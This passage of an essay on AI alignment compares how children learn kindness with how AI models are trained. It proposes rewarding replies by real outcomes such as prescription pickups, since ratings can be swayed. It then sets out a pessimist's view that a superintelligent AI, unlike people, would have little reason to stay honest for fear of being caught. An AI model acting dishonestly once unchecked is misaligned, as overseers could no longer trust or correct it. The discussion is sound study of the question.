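The comparison is weakest for receiving care, since nothing in training clearly corresponds to being fed or comforted. This doesn't prove that a model can't learn care, because the mice that watched through a clear barrier learned to rescue pups without contact. But their own mothers had presumably cared for them, so the result doesn't show what observation alone can teach.

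Developers could do more to make up for a model's lack of experience with the results of its help. For example, with the permission of the widower who has stopped taking his blood pressure tablets, a company could check a month later whether he had started collecting his prescriptions again. It could then reward the replies that tended to lead to this. Prescription records would be harder for the model to influence than his rating of the conversation, but they would still be imperfect, since he might collect the tablets and not take them.

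The difference in power between children and AI is the hardest to remove. Children learn to be kind among people who can stop them, and most of them grow up to be roughly as powerful as everyone else. Byrnes is unsure whether human kindness would survive without that balance, and presents both sides as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks people stay honest partly because they might get caught, which a superintelligent AI would have little reason to fear. The optimist replies that people also act well out of pride in their own character, and cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble".
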